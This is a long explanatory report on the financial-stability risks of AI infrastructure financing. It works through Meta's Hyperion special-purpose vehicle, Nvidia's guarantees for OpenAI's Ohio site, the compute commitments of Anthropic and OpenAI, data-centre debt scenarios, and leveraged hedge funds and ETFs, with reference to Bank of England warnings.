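In South Korea, *BOE "AI 빅테크 4조달러 규모 금융시스템 리스크"* (황, 2026) cited Bloomberg in describing the $4 trillion as the scale of the hyperscalers' links with the financial system. That description fits bonds and bank loans reasonably well but fits purchase commitments poorly, because the companies owe those payments to chipmakers, power companies and other suppliers. If a hyperscaler failed to pay for chips, the chipmaker would take the first loss, and a bank would be affected only if the chipmaker then struggled to repay its own loans. Leases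 fall in between, since the landlord has often borrowed against the rent.

A better measure of the link with banks is the amount they have at risk. The Fed put the exposure of the largest American banking groups at close to $1 trillion, according to Lichtenberg. Even that figure covers many borrowers besides the hyperscalers, including data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies.

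A separate $4 trillion figure was in the news the same month, but the similarity is a coincidence. In the week before the Report came out, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though Morningstar noted that prices then partly rebounded. This fall in share prices did not change what any hyperscaler owed.

### The total beside cash flow and assets

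At their latest rates, Amazon and Alphabet each generate almost $170 billion a year in operating cash flow. If the other four companies together generate roughly as much as these two, the six have about $675 billion a year. The $4 trillion would then equal about six years of their operating cash flow, before any spending on projects outside these commitments.

The burden depends on when the payments fall due. If $3 trillion of the total were commitments spread evenly over 15 years, the companies would owe $200 billion a year. Over five years, they would owe $600 billion a year, nearly all of the assumed cash flow. The real burden would be somewhat lighter in either case, because some of the commitments are for electricity and rent, and operating cash flow is calculated after companies have paid for electricity and much of their rent. Chip purchases are not deducted from operating cash flow,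 so commitments to buy chips don't lighten the burden in this way.

Comparing the $4 trillion with the companies' present assets would make the companies look weaker than they are. An order for chips adds to the commitments when a company signs it, but the chips do not become an asset until they arrive. The same is true of a lease that has not begun. As the companies pay, they will acquire equipment and the use of buildings, which may or may not be worth what they cost. Guarantees are less favourable, because a company usually has to pay on one after the guaranteed project has lost value.

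The Bank is concerned that these arrangements make it harder to judge whether the companies could keep up with "potential future liabilities", as Morningstar quotes it. If two companies each had $500 billion of obligations, one mostly in 20-year leases and the other mostly in chips due next year, the second would need far more cash in the next twelve months.

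## Off-balance-sheet vehicles and circular deals

Many of the hyperscalers' leases and guarantees support special purpose vehicles (SPVs), whose "opacity" the Bank of England considers a risk, according to Morningstar. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is a useful example because the main terms of its financing are public.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American private credit firm. The funds own 80% of the venture and must pay the same share of the roughly $27 billion cost of building the campus, or about $21.6 billion. Meta owns the other 20% and must pay about $5.4 billion. The budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips.

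Meta put in land and half-finished buildings, and the Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash. The venture then paid Meta about $3 billion, so Meta recovered money at the start of the deal.

Blue Owl raised part of its contribution by selling debt privately to the bond fund manager PIMCO and a few other investors. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025). The borrower is an SPV called Beignet Investor. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column in a bond-market magazine, puts the total at $27.3 billion. The bond is larger than Blue Owl's share of the building costs, probably in part because Beignet has to pay interest for more than three years before it receives any rent. *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, dates the first leases to June 2029 and says that Laidley, a company beneath Beignet,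 will own the campus.

Beignet can repay its lenders only from Meta's rent, a sale of the campus or a payment by Meta under a guarantee. The rent alone would not have supported such a large loan, because Meta has committed to only four years, with options to extend. According to findvalue23, Meta can stay for up to five four-year terms.

Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost value, it would make a payment to help Beignet repay the lenders. The guarantee is capped, and the lenders would bear any loss above the cap.

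Meta has also taken on much of the construction risk. If the campus is late, Meta must still pay full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits, findvalue23 writes. Meta also covers any costs above 105% of the budget, so the partners share only roughly the first $1.35 billion of an overrun. With this support, the rating agency S&P graded the bonds only one notch below Meta, according to AI CERTs, a training company's website.

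The structure was expensive. IFR reports that the bonds paid more interest than Meta's own debt and rose by about 10 points when trading began. On $27.3 billion of bonds, that is a paper gain of about $2.7 billion for the first buyers, who evidently got generous terms. Meta probably pays much of the extra interest through its rent, in return for the right to leave and for keeping the debt off its balance sheet.

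### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

American accounting rules require a company to include an SPV's assets and debts in its own accounts if it is the SPV's "primary beneficiary". Longport's *"Implicit Guarantee" but "Not Consolidated"!* explains that, to qualify, a company must have the power to direct the activities that most affect the SPV's economic performance, and must also bear significant losses or have a right to significant benefits.

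Meta would struggle to argue that it has no significant losses to bear, given its guarantee and its 20% stake, so its case for keeping the venture off its balance sheet depends on showing that it lacks power over the venture. In its 2025 annual report, Meta said that it could not direct the activities that mattered most to the venture's performance. Longport notes that Blue Owl controls the venture's board. But Meta manages the construction and the property, and it will rent the whole campus. Whether Meta has power therefore depends on whether running the campus matters more to the venture's performance than deciding how to finance it or what to do with it if Meta leaves.

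EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the company's conclusion but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label auditors use for especially difficult judgements. IFR points out that another auditor could require a company with a similar deal to include the debt on its balance sheet. Two hyperscalers with nearly identical contracts might then report very different borrowings.

Meta still disclosed the risk in its accounts, saying it could lose at most $45.95 billion over the life of the deal, about 1.7 times the cost of building the campus. But Moody's argued in February 2026 that hyperscalers' disclosures may not fully show what they owe.

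When the leases begin, Meta will have to record the rent only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay, which could be as little as four years. Doble (2026) explains in *$27 Billion in Off-Balance-Sheet Exposure Lives in a Footnote* that Meta does not have to record a liability for the guarantee until a payment becomes "probable". A payment could become probable if demand for data centres fell and Meta planned to leave. If Meta gained control of the venture, for instance by buying out Blue Owl, all of Beignet's debt would move onto Meta's accounts at once.

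Lenders could see a company's reported debts rise because data centres had lost value, just when its profits were falling and it most needed to borrow.

### Following the money in a circular deal

Circular financing can make a company look more successful than it is without breaking any accounting rules. Suppose a chip supplier pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buy $30 billion of computing equipment from it over three years. In the first year, the developer spends the $10 billion on its first order. The supplier gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue, and the developer gets the equipment.

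If the equipment cost $2.5 billion to make, the supplier also reports a profit of $7.5 billion. The $10 billion it paid for the shares does not reduce that profit, because accountants treat the shares as an asset. Yet the supplier has $2.5 billion less cash than when it began.

The developer must find the other $20 billion from customers, lenders or new shareholders. If it succeeds, the supplier receives $30 billion over the three years and spends $10 billion on shares and $7.5 billion on equipment. It ends up with $12.5 billion more cash and still owns the shares. The table shows what happens if the developer instead fails after one year.

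| Supplier's position | Cash | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the developer's shares | –$10bn | No effect |
| Sells the first equipment | +$10bn | +$10bn |
| Pays to make the equipment | –$2.5bn | –$2.5bn |
| **After one year** | **–$2.5bn** | **+$7.5bn** |
| Developer fails and the shares become worthless | No effect | –$10bn |
| **Final result** | **–$2.5bn** | **–$2.5bn** |

Total profit eventually matches total cash, but for a year the supplier looks much more successful than it is. Shareholders may have bought its stock because of that year's results. If the supplier overpaid for the developer's shares, it should have treated the excess as a discount and reported less revenue. That rule is hard to apply when the developer is unlisted, because its shares have no market price.

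An investor who owns shares in both companies is less diversified than it appears. A fund might hold $90 million of shares in the supplier, which the stock market values at $1 trillion, and $10 million in the developer. If the developer fails, the fund loses its $10 million. The supplier loses its $10 billion stake in the developer and $7.5 billion a year of profit that shareholders had expected to continue. If they valued the supplier at 20 times its annual profit, the lost profit reduces its value by $150 billion. Together with the lost stake, that is a fall of 16%, which costs the fund another $14.4 million, more than half of its total loss.

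The deal in this example is only partly circular, because the supplier's own money funds at most a third of the $30 billion order. Funding for the rest depends on whether the developer can find customers or other backers, as with any large order from a young company.

### Nvidia's money in its own market

Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers need, has become a major investor in the industry it supplies. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to 26 July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). Its investments include AI developers and firms that finance data centres, though not every company it has invested in is a customer.

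Nvidia made a profit of $118 billion in those six months, but its operations brought in only $74.4 billion of cash. The profit included $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings. Customers owed it $24.6 billion more than at the start of the period. The investor Tunguz calculates that they were taking 60 days to pay, up from 45. Fast-growing companies are often owed more as their sales rise, but slower payment means Nvidia is also giving its customers credit for longer.

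Other support goes to AI clouds, companies that buy chips and rent out the computing power. *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*, by Peddie, quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, on some of these deals. Nvidia earns revenue when it sells the equipment and, if certain conditions are met, also takes a share of what the cloud company earns from renting it out. Nvidia has also committed to buy some capacity if cloud companies cannot sell it, according to the financial research firm Hudson Labs. Nvidia could therefore report a sale of chips and later pay to use the same chips.

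Most of Nvidia's revenue does not depend on this kind of help. Kress expects the leading AI developers to provide about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Nvidia's dependence on these developers could be greater if the estimate leaves out chips that cloud companies buy to serve them.

### The Ohio guarantee

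Nvidia's largest commitment supports a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build it, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, will rent it for 20 years. Rooprai and Bautzer reported the terms in August 2026 in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. Nvidia put $1.5 billion into SB Energy and promised to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults. In return, it will be the site's exclusive chip supplier.

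OpenAI has grown faster than its ability to borrow for decades on its own credit. SB Energy needs lenders, and Nvidia's guarantee of OpenAI's rent gives them a claim on a much richer company. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) therefore describes it as a substitute for a credit rating.

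If OpenAI missed the rent, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price and, if it found none, try to sell the site, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*. Only then would Nvidia cover any remaining shortfall from an agreed minimum value. The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays rent.

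OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payments. State of AI calls this a loop, because Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying its rent. OpenAI's promise would have value if it missed payments and later recovered, but very little if it went bankrupt.

Nvidia argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that the deal is not circular, because OpenAI will pay the rent. This is a fair answer to the charge that Nvidia is simply giving OpenAI money to buy chips. Apart from the $1.5 billion for SB Energy, the arrangement requires no Nvidia cash unless OpenAI defaults. But Nvidia's promise helps create demand for its products, since each generation of chips at the site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue.

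Nvidia also argues that other companies would want the site if OpenAI left. That is plausible while computing power is scarce, but an OpenAI bankruptcy would probably coincide with weaker demand from other AI developers. Nobody has yet had to find a new tenant for a campus of this size. Nvidia could then face a large payment and lose chip sales at the same time.

Nvidia's maximum liability under all its guarantees had reached $118 billion by October, up $9.5 billion in a quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). It had paid nothing under them so far. The maximum is less than two quarters' profit at the rate Nvidia earned in the quarter to 25 October, when it made $65.3 billion. The company could probably survive the full loss, but whatever caused the loss would also hurt its shareholders.

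### Why losses are hard to trace

In both deals, lenders depend on a tenant with which they have no direct contract. An insurer might own bonds issued by Meta and by Beignet, and classify the first as technology and the second as property. Both would lose value if Meta got into difficulty. In Ohio, a bank that lends to SB Energy may treat the loan as safe because Nvidia supports it, while an investor in Nvidia's bonds relies on Nvidia's future sales. Both the bank and the investor depend on OpenAI, but they might not realise this unless it failed.

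Lenders also need details that are missing from the headline figures. State of AI found that Nvidia's August filing did not give the minimum value Nvidia had guaranteed for each lease. Under the same $105 billion cap, a new tenant paying half OpenAI's rent might leave Nvidia owing nothing if those values are low, but could leave it owing tens of billions of dollars if they are high.

Regulators have a similar problem. A bank supervisor can ask how much a bank has lent to a private credit fund, but the answer may not show which data centres the fund has financed or when their tenants can leave. Even with every contract, the supervisor would still have to judge how many of the guarantees could fall due at the same time. According to Morningstar, the Bank warned that the commitments "could come under strain" if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

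Despite the opacity, investors have some information about these deals. Meta disclosed its maximum loss, and its auditor drew attention to the accounting. Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day when reports in July suggested that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the Ohio site, according to Fortune (2026). Investors have much less chance of assessing less visible deals, such as a private loan to a smaller developer, and few can add up all the loans that depend on a single tenant.

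### The case for these deals

Companies have long used SPVs to build power stations, pipelines and toll roads. An owner borrows against one project, a customer signs a long contract, and lenders receive the income. Hyperion's bonds finance the buildings and power equipment, while Meta pays for the chips, so the bonds suit investors who want long-term income.

An SPV can also spread risk. If Meta had paid for Hyperion by itself, its shareholders would have borne all of any loss in the campus's value. Under the deal, Blue Owl's investors could lose money too, and Meta has more freedom to leave. The guarantee returns part of the risk to Meta, so Meta benefits less than its 20% stake suggests. The guarantee also protects lenders but makes them more dependent on Meta.

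Supplier finance is equally ordinary. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and a supplier often understands its customers and products better than a bank does. Nvidia argues that AI developers have more demand than they can serve but lack the long credit history needed to borrow for 20 years. If that is right, a guarantee allows a data centre to be built sooner, and there would have been paying users for it anyway. Danni Hewson of the British investment platform AJ Bell told Rooprai and Bautzer that some circularity was inevitable in an industry with so few large companies. She thought the real test was whether the investments earned decent returns.

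### The comparison with telecom lending

Critics often compare these deals with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone and data network equipment, lent new network operators the money to buy it. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young American operator that went bankrupt in 2001. When investors stopped funding these operators, the equipment makers lost their loans and future sales at the same time. Nvidia would face both kinds of loss if OpenAI failed.

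Nvidia could absorb the loss much more easily than Lucent, which was short of cash when its customers began to fail. Nvidia earned more than $65 billion in a single quarter, and most of its customers can pay without its help. The telecom operators had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time, while data-centre operators in 2026 still had customers waiting for capacity.

In other respects, the AI deals look riskier. Nearly 90% of Nvidia's maximum guarantee exposure relates to one tenant. Much of the unused cable from the telecom boom remained useful for decades, so later owners could buy it cheaply and use it. A data-centre building may also remain useful, but chips that sit idle for five years will probably be worth very little.

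## What happens if AI revenue falls short

The Bank of England is most concerned that investors could trigger stress by cutting their forecasts of AI revenue, which can happen while actual revenue is still rising. In July, the Bank had written that AI borrowing could become a source of stress if expected earnings failed to emerge, according to the trade publication Hedgeweek.

The valuation of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how much growth investors already assume. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. To reach PitchBook's range, it would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% a year for four years. If it grew by 30% a year,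 its revenue would nearly triple to about $194 billion, which is still far below that range.

Lower forecasts matter to lenders because some AI companies rely on new funding to meet existing commitments. A developer that loses money has to borrow or sell shares to pay for its computing. If investors expect less from it, they offer less for its shares and charge more for loans, so it can run out of cash even if it keeps all its customers.

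### From the user's bill to the lender

Most of Anthropic's customers pay based on how much they use its models, and these fees made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*). Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that they had not yet received.

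The developer owes the first large fixed payment. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon for computing, and with some exceptions it must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity (Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026)). If its users spend less, its income falls at once, but most of its computing bill stays the same.

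The cloud provider has fixed payments to make, including rent, electricity contracts, chip orders and interest on its bonds. If a developer stops paying, Amazon can cover these payments with income from its shops and advertising. A small cloud company with two or three large customers may have no other source of money and could miss its rent. The data-centre owner would then struggle to pay interest and repay its loan on dates fixed before the building opened. The lenders also owe money to pensioners or depositors.

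Some contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX can count on only about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion. This protects Anthropic but leaves SpaceX with the risk of idle computers. SpaceX could use some of them itself, since it trains its own models at the same sites, according to its share prospectus, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

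Investors already treat these companies as connected. In April 2026, after a report that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users, shares in Oracle fell 7.7%, CoreWeave 7.4% and SoftBank 10%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. All three have a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth.

### When demand falls

A hypothetical data centre cost $10 billion, funded by $2 billion from its owners and $8 billion of debt at 7%, so it owes $560 million a year in interest. Its tenant pays $1.1 billion a year in rent, and running costs are $200 million, which leaves $900 million. Dividing that by the $560 million of interest gives an interest coverage ratio of 1.6. If the ratio falls below 1, the data centre does not earn enough to pay its interest.

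If the tenant leaves and the next one pays only 60% of the old rent, income falls to $660 million. Running costs are still $200 million, so the money available to lenders falls by almost half, to $460 million. Coverage drops to 0.8, leaving the owner $100 million a year short.

Rent could fall 31% before the owner failed to cover the interest alone. If the owner also repaid the loan through equal annual payments over 20 years, it would owe about $755 million a year, and a 14% fall in rent would cause a shortfall.

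A long lease protects lenders from a fall in market rents, but only until it ends or the tenant fails.

### Late buildings and missing power

Delays can cause losses even when demand is strong. The Bank of England found that uncertainty over the pace of data-centre development had contributed to the recent swings in asset prices. If the power connection in the example comes a year late, the owner collects no rent that year but still owes $560 million in interest. Lenders might add this to the loan, which would raise the debt to $8.56 billion and annual interest to $599 million. Once the building opened, coverage would be 1.5, which is manageable unless the tenant has a right to cancel or the chips are already losing value in storage.

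The developer that was waiting for the building must turn customers away or rent computing elsewhere at short notice. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at a significantly higher price than it pays under its long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's move from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million mainly to this spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

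Tighter credit can itself cause delays. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic warned investors that some of its suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build sites, and that capacity may arrive late or not at all if they can't get it.

Delays at other sites help lenders to finished data centres, because they keep computing capacity scarce and rents high. The risk is that the delayed sites all open together after demand has slowed.

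### Chips that lose value before the debt is repaid

A company that borrows $4 billion towards $5 billion of chips and repays $800 million a year owes $2.4 billion after two years. If the chips lose a fifth of their original price each year, they are then worth $3 billion, enough to repay the lenders. If better chips come out and the old ones lose 40% of their remaining value each year, they are worth only $1.8 billion, and a forced sale would leave the lenders $600 million short. The lenders would still be repaid in full if the chips earned enough in use, so they need either a reliable customer or a good resale price.

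Shorter chip lives would also reduce profits at companies that have no trouble paying their debts. A hyperscaler that buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years deducts $10 billion a year from its profit. If it decides after two years that they will last only four years in total, it must deduct the remaining $40 billion over the next two years, or $20 billion a year. The accounting change costs no cash, but the company must buy replacements two years earlier than planned.

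In autumn 2026 there was little sign of a glut of AI chips. Anthropic paid extra for immediate capacity, which it would hardly have done if plenty of usable chips had been idle. Its long contracts were cheaper, which may mean that suppliers expected prices to fall, but suppliers also accept lower prices in return for a guaranteed customer.

### Refinancing at higher rates

Many borrowers need a new loan to repay the old one. If the $8 billion in the example falls due and lenders now want 9%, annual interest rises to $720 million and coverage falls to 1.25. The lenders will also revalue the site. If it is now worth $8 billion and they lend only 80% of that, the new loan is $6.4 billion, and the owners have to find the remaining $1.6 billion or risk losing the data centre.

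| What happens to the data centre | Rent less running costs | Annual interest | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | $900m | $560m | 1.6 |
| Rent falls 20% | $680m | $560m | 1.2 |
| Rent falls 40% | $460m | $560m | 0.8 |
| Opening is a year late | $900m | $599m | 1.5 |
| Refinancing at 9% | $900m | $720m | 1.25 |
| Rent falls 20% and refinancing at 9% | $680m | $720m | 0.9 |

The owner can survive a 20% fall in rent or a 9% interest rate, but not both. Both could easily happen at once, since lenders charge more when they doubt that an owner will keep its tenants. The Bank of England judged in November that higher borrowing costs had already increased refinancing pressure on companies, particularly weaker ones. Higher borrowing costs will have little effect for years on a hyperscaler with 20-year fixed-rate bonds.

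### What Anthropic has promised to pay

At the start of November, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, but the payments run until 2045. EconoTimes gives enough detail to estimate when they fall due.

| Period | Committed payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
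| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $69.8bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $378bn | About $116bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448bn | About $30bn |

If Anthropic's annualised revenue stayed at $68 billion, the first year's payments on these commitments would slightly exceed it. By the late 2020s, revenue would have to be about 70% higher than in the third quarter of 2026 to match the payments, and the company will also have to pay staff and other suppliers.

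Anthropic can cancel some of these commitments, but less than the $213.8 billion, roughly a quarter of the total, that is under agreements that it or a supplier may be able to end, or that depend on conditions. Those conditions include the supplier finding finance, a site and regulatory approval, so some of the contracts will lapse only if the supplier fails to deliver. Only $4.3 billion of the next year's $69.8 billion is in this category. Even without the $213.8 billion, the commitments would be ten times annualised revenue. The total also excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed amount.

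Anthropic has a large financial cushion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice its committed payments for the next year, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. In November it raised another $81 billion by listing on the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

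### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Landymore. The headline *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stall to the company's newest model. OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding subscriptions to projected customer usage, so it has not earned $50 billion in a year.

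OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Gizmodo, and Landymore reports that it grew 50% in the third. Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $10 billion, against an operating loss of $13.5 billion, so OpenAI spent more than $2.30 for every dollar it earned.

In the spring, The Next Web put OpenAI's computing commitments at $600 billion, 12 times the company's annualised revenue in November. The ratio is close to Anthropic's, but Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. OpenAI needs investors to cover its losses, and it was reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, and they followed a quarter of 50% growth. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast and it is finding new customers in cybersecurity.

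### Will demand justify the spending?

The optimists' best evidence is how quickly customers have increased their spending. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Rijo also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. They evidently find the product useful, though they could cut back just as quickly.

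Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. With that much cash, the company can get through a few bad quarters. Mowshowitz thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

Cloud providers also have signed orders, including Amazon's $578 billion, and these contracts are better evidence of demand than a forecast. But if Amazon's figure includes the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised, nearly a fifth of it depends on one developer's ability to pay. Orders from AI developers are not independent evidence of demand when the developers are relying on the same hoped-for growth.

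The hyperscalers' other businesses offer stronger protection. Alphabet made $26.2 billion in one quarter, and people would keep using its search engine if AI revenue fell short. It could afford to pay rent on half-empty data centres for years. But this protects Alphabet's bondholders more than it protects lenders to a special purpose vehicle.

Sceptics can point to how much revenue is needed to recover the investment in AI. The Bank of England staff article *All chips in!* cites a McKinsey estimate that AI data centres will need $5.2 trillion of investment by 2030. If the buildings and equipment last ten years on average, users will have to pay $520 billion a year to recover that cost, before electricity, wages or profit. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October was $80 billion, according to Sacra. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $130 billion, a quarter of the $520 billion.

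That comparison is too harsh, because many other companies sell AI services, and hyperscalers also use AI to earn more from advertising and other products. Most of the $5.2 trillion was also unspent when McKinsey made its estimate, and companies can build less if customers don't come. Even so, they will need several more years of fast growth to pay for what they plan to build. The evidence from 2026 makes that growth plausible, but companies are borrowing on the assumption that it will continue.

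### Why falling prices cut both ways

When the price of an AI task halves, customers have to use twice as much for revenue to stay the same. So far, their use has grown by much more than that. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, yet revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

Data-centre owners need customers to use more computing, and that use can fall even when an AI developer's revenue rises. If a developer halves its prices and people then run three times as many tasks, its revenue rises by 50%. If the price fell because a new model needs only a quarter of the computing for each task, total demand for computing drops by 25%, which leaves some data centres empty even though the developer and its users are better off. If the price fell because of a price war, and each task needs as much computing as before,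 demand for computing triples. The data centres are then full, but the developer has to pay for three times the computing with only 50% more revenue.

Even a moderate price war could hurt investors. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. It calculated that a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. If usage and costs stayed the same, a price cut of about 14% would reduce the margin to 35%.

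Some of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, which the Bank of England says companies could run more cheaply than proprietary ones. A customer that switches still needs computing, but may rent it from a different cloud provider. Total demand for computing might not fall, even if the data centres built for OpenAI or Anthropic lost business.

### How lenders can lose on a technology that works

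Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, described several ways this could happen in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). AI could produce useful results but earn less than investors expected, or earn as much as they expected but later. He also repeated his warning about pricing every competitor as a winner, and added that a loss of public trust in AI could reduce the value of these companies. He remarked that "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science" and did not say that there was a bubble.

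A delay in revenue is worse for lenders than for shareholders. Shareholders can wait until 2032 for a data centre to fill up, but a loan due in 2030 has to be repaid that year. Lenders also get only their money back and 7% interest, however well AI does, so a few big successes will not make up for the loans that fail.

Competition can cause losses even if everyone forecasts total demand correctly. If three developers each expect to win half the market and rent enough computing to serve it, together they have rented 50% more than the market needs.

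In the earlier example, a 40% fall in rent left the data centre with $460 million a year, too little to pay the interest on its debt. If the lenders took it over and sold it for $5 billion, they would lose $3 billion and the original owners would lose all of their $2 billion. The buyer would earn 9.2% a year on its $5 billion at the lower rent. The data centre would stay open, and its new tenant would pay 40% less than the old one.

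## How losses could reach other markets

Lenders who lose $3 billion on a data centre may have to sell other assets to pay their own creditors and investors. A fall in AI shares can force sales even faster, because anyone who bought the shares with borrowed money may have to repay some of it within days. How far the losses spread depends on how much the holders of AI shares and debt have borrowed, and on what else they own.

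### Hedge funds and their prime brokers

A hedge fund usually borrows from a prime broker, the part of a large bank that lends to funds, holds their assets as security and carries out their trades. If the assets fall in value, the prime broker can make a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities at short notice.

Suppose a fund has $25 million of its own and borrows $75 million to buy $100 million of AI shares. Its leverage is four, because its assets are four times its own money. The shares then fall 10%. The fund still owes $75 million, so the $10 million loss reduces its own money to $15 million and raises its leverage to six. To get back to four, it must sell $30 million of its remaining $90 million of shares and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan.

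| | Shares | Loan | Fund's own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100m | $75m | $25m | 4 |
| After a 10% fall | $90m | $75m | $15m | 6 |
| After selling $30m of shares | $60m | $45m | $15m | 4 |

A fund with leverage of four has to sell three times what it lost, because the multiple is the leverage minus one. A fund with leverage of two would sell only $10 million after a $10 million loss. If the sales push the price down again, every fund that borrowed to buy the same shares loses more and may have to sell too.

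A fund can get the same result from a swap, a contract in which the bank pays the fund any gain on a set of shares and the fund pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. Bankers call this synthetic leverage, because the fund is exposed to the shares without taking out a loan. Bailey said in the Bank of England's *Opening remarks* (2026) on the July Report that UK banks were providing hedge funds with more synthetic leverage and margin loans, and that prime brokerage balances were at record levels.

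Many funds are less exposed to the whole market than the one in the example because they also bet against some shares, by borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. In early November 2026, Goldman Sachs' American clients of this type had total positions worth 207.5% of their own money, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman U.S. Long-Short Clients Cut Leverage as Tech Leads Net Selling* (2026). But their bets on rising prices exceeded their bets on falling prices by only 43.3% of their own money. If every share fell 10%, they would lose about 4% of their own money.

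This protection weakens when many funds cut their positions together. Selling the shares they own pushes those prices down, and buying back the shares they have bet against pushes those prices up, so the funds lose on both. On 22 October, Goldman's basket of hedge funds' favourite shares fell 4.2%, its worst day since 2011, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds unwind AI bets as tech selloff accelerates*.

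### Leveraged exchange-traded funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is an investment fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. A twofold leveraged ETF aims to give investors twice the daily return of an index or a single share. If investors put in $100 million, the fund uses loans or derivatives to get $200 million of exposure.

If the share falls 10%, the fund loses $20 million. Investors now have $80 million in it, so it needs $160 million of exposure to double the next day's return. Its exposure is still $180 million, so it must sell $20 million. If the share had risen 10%, the fund would have had to buy $20 million. It therefore sells after every fall and buys after every rise, whatever its manager thinks the share is worth. Other traders can estimate how much it will sell before the market closes, and may sell first.

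The FPC cites South Korea as evidence that this selling can make a fall worse. On 27 May 2026, South Korea approved 16 twofold ETFs that each track either Samsung or SK Hynix, the country's two big memory-chip makers. MacroMicro's *Who's Got the Leverage* reports that trading in them reached 212 trillion won in June, and that the head of the financial regulator has said he regrets the approval. It also cites an estimate by the investment bank Nomura that a 1% move in the underlying shares could force $9 billion of trades.

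That estimate looks too high for these funds alone. A twofold ETF has to trade $2 for every $100 invested when the share moves 1%, so $9 billion of trades would require $450 billion of investors' money. All of June's trading in the funds was worth less than half that. Nomura may have included other leveraged products or assumed a larger price move.
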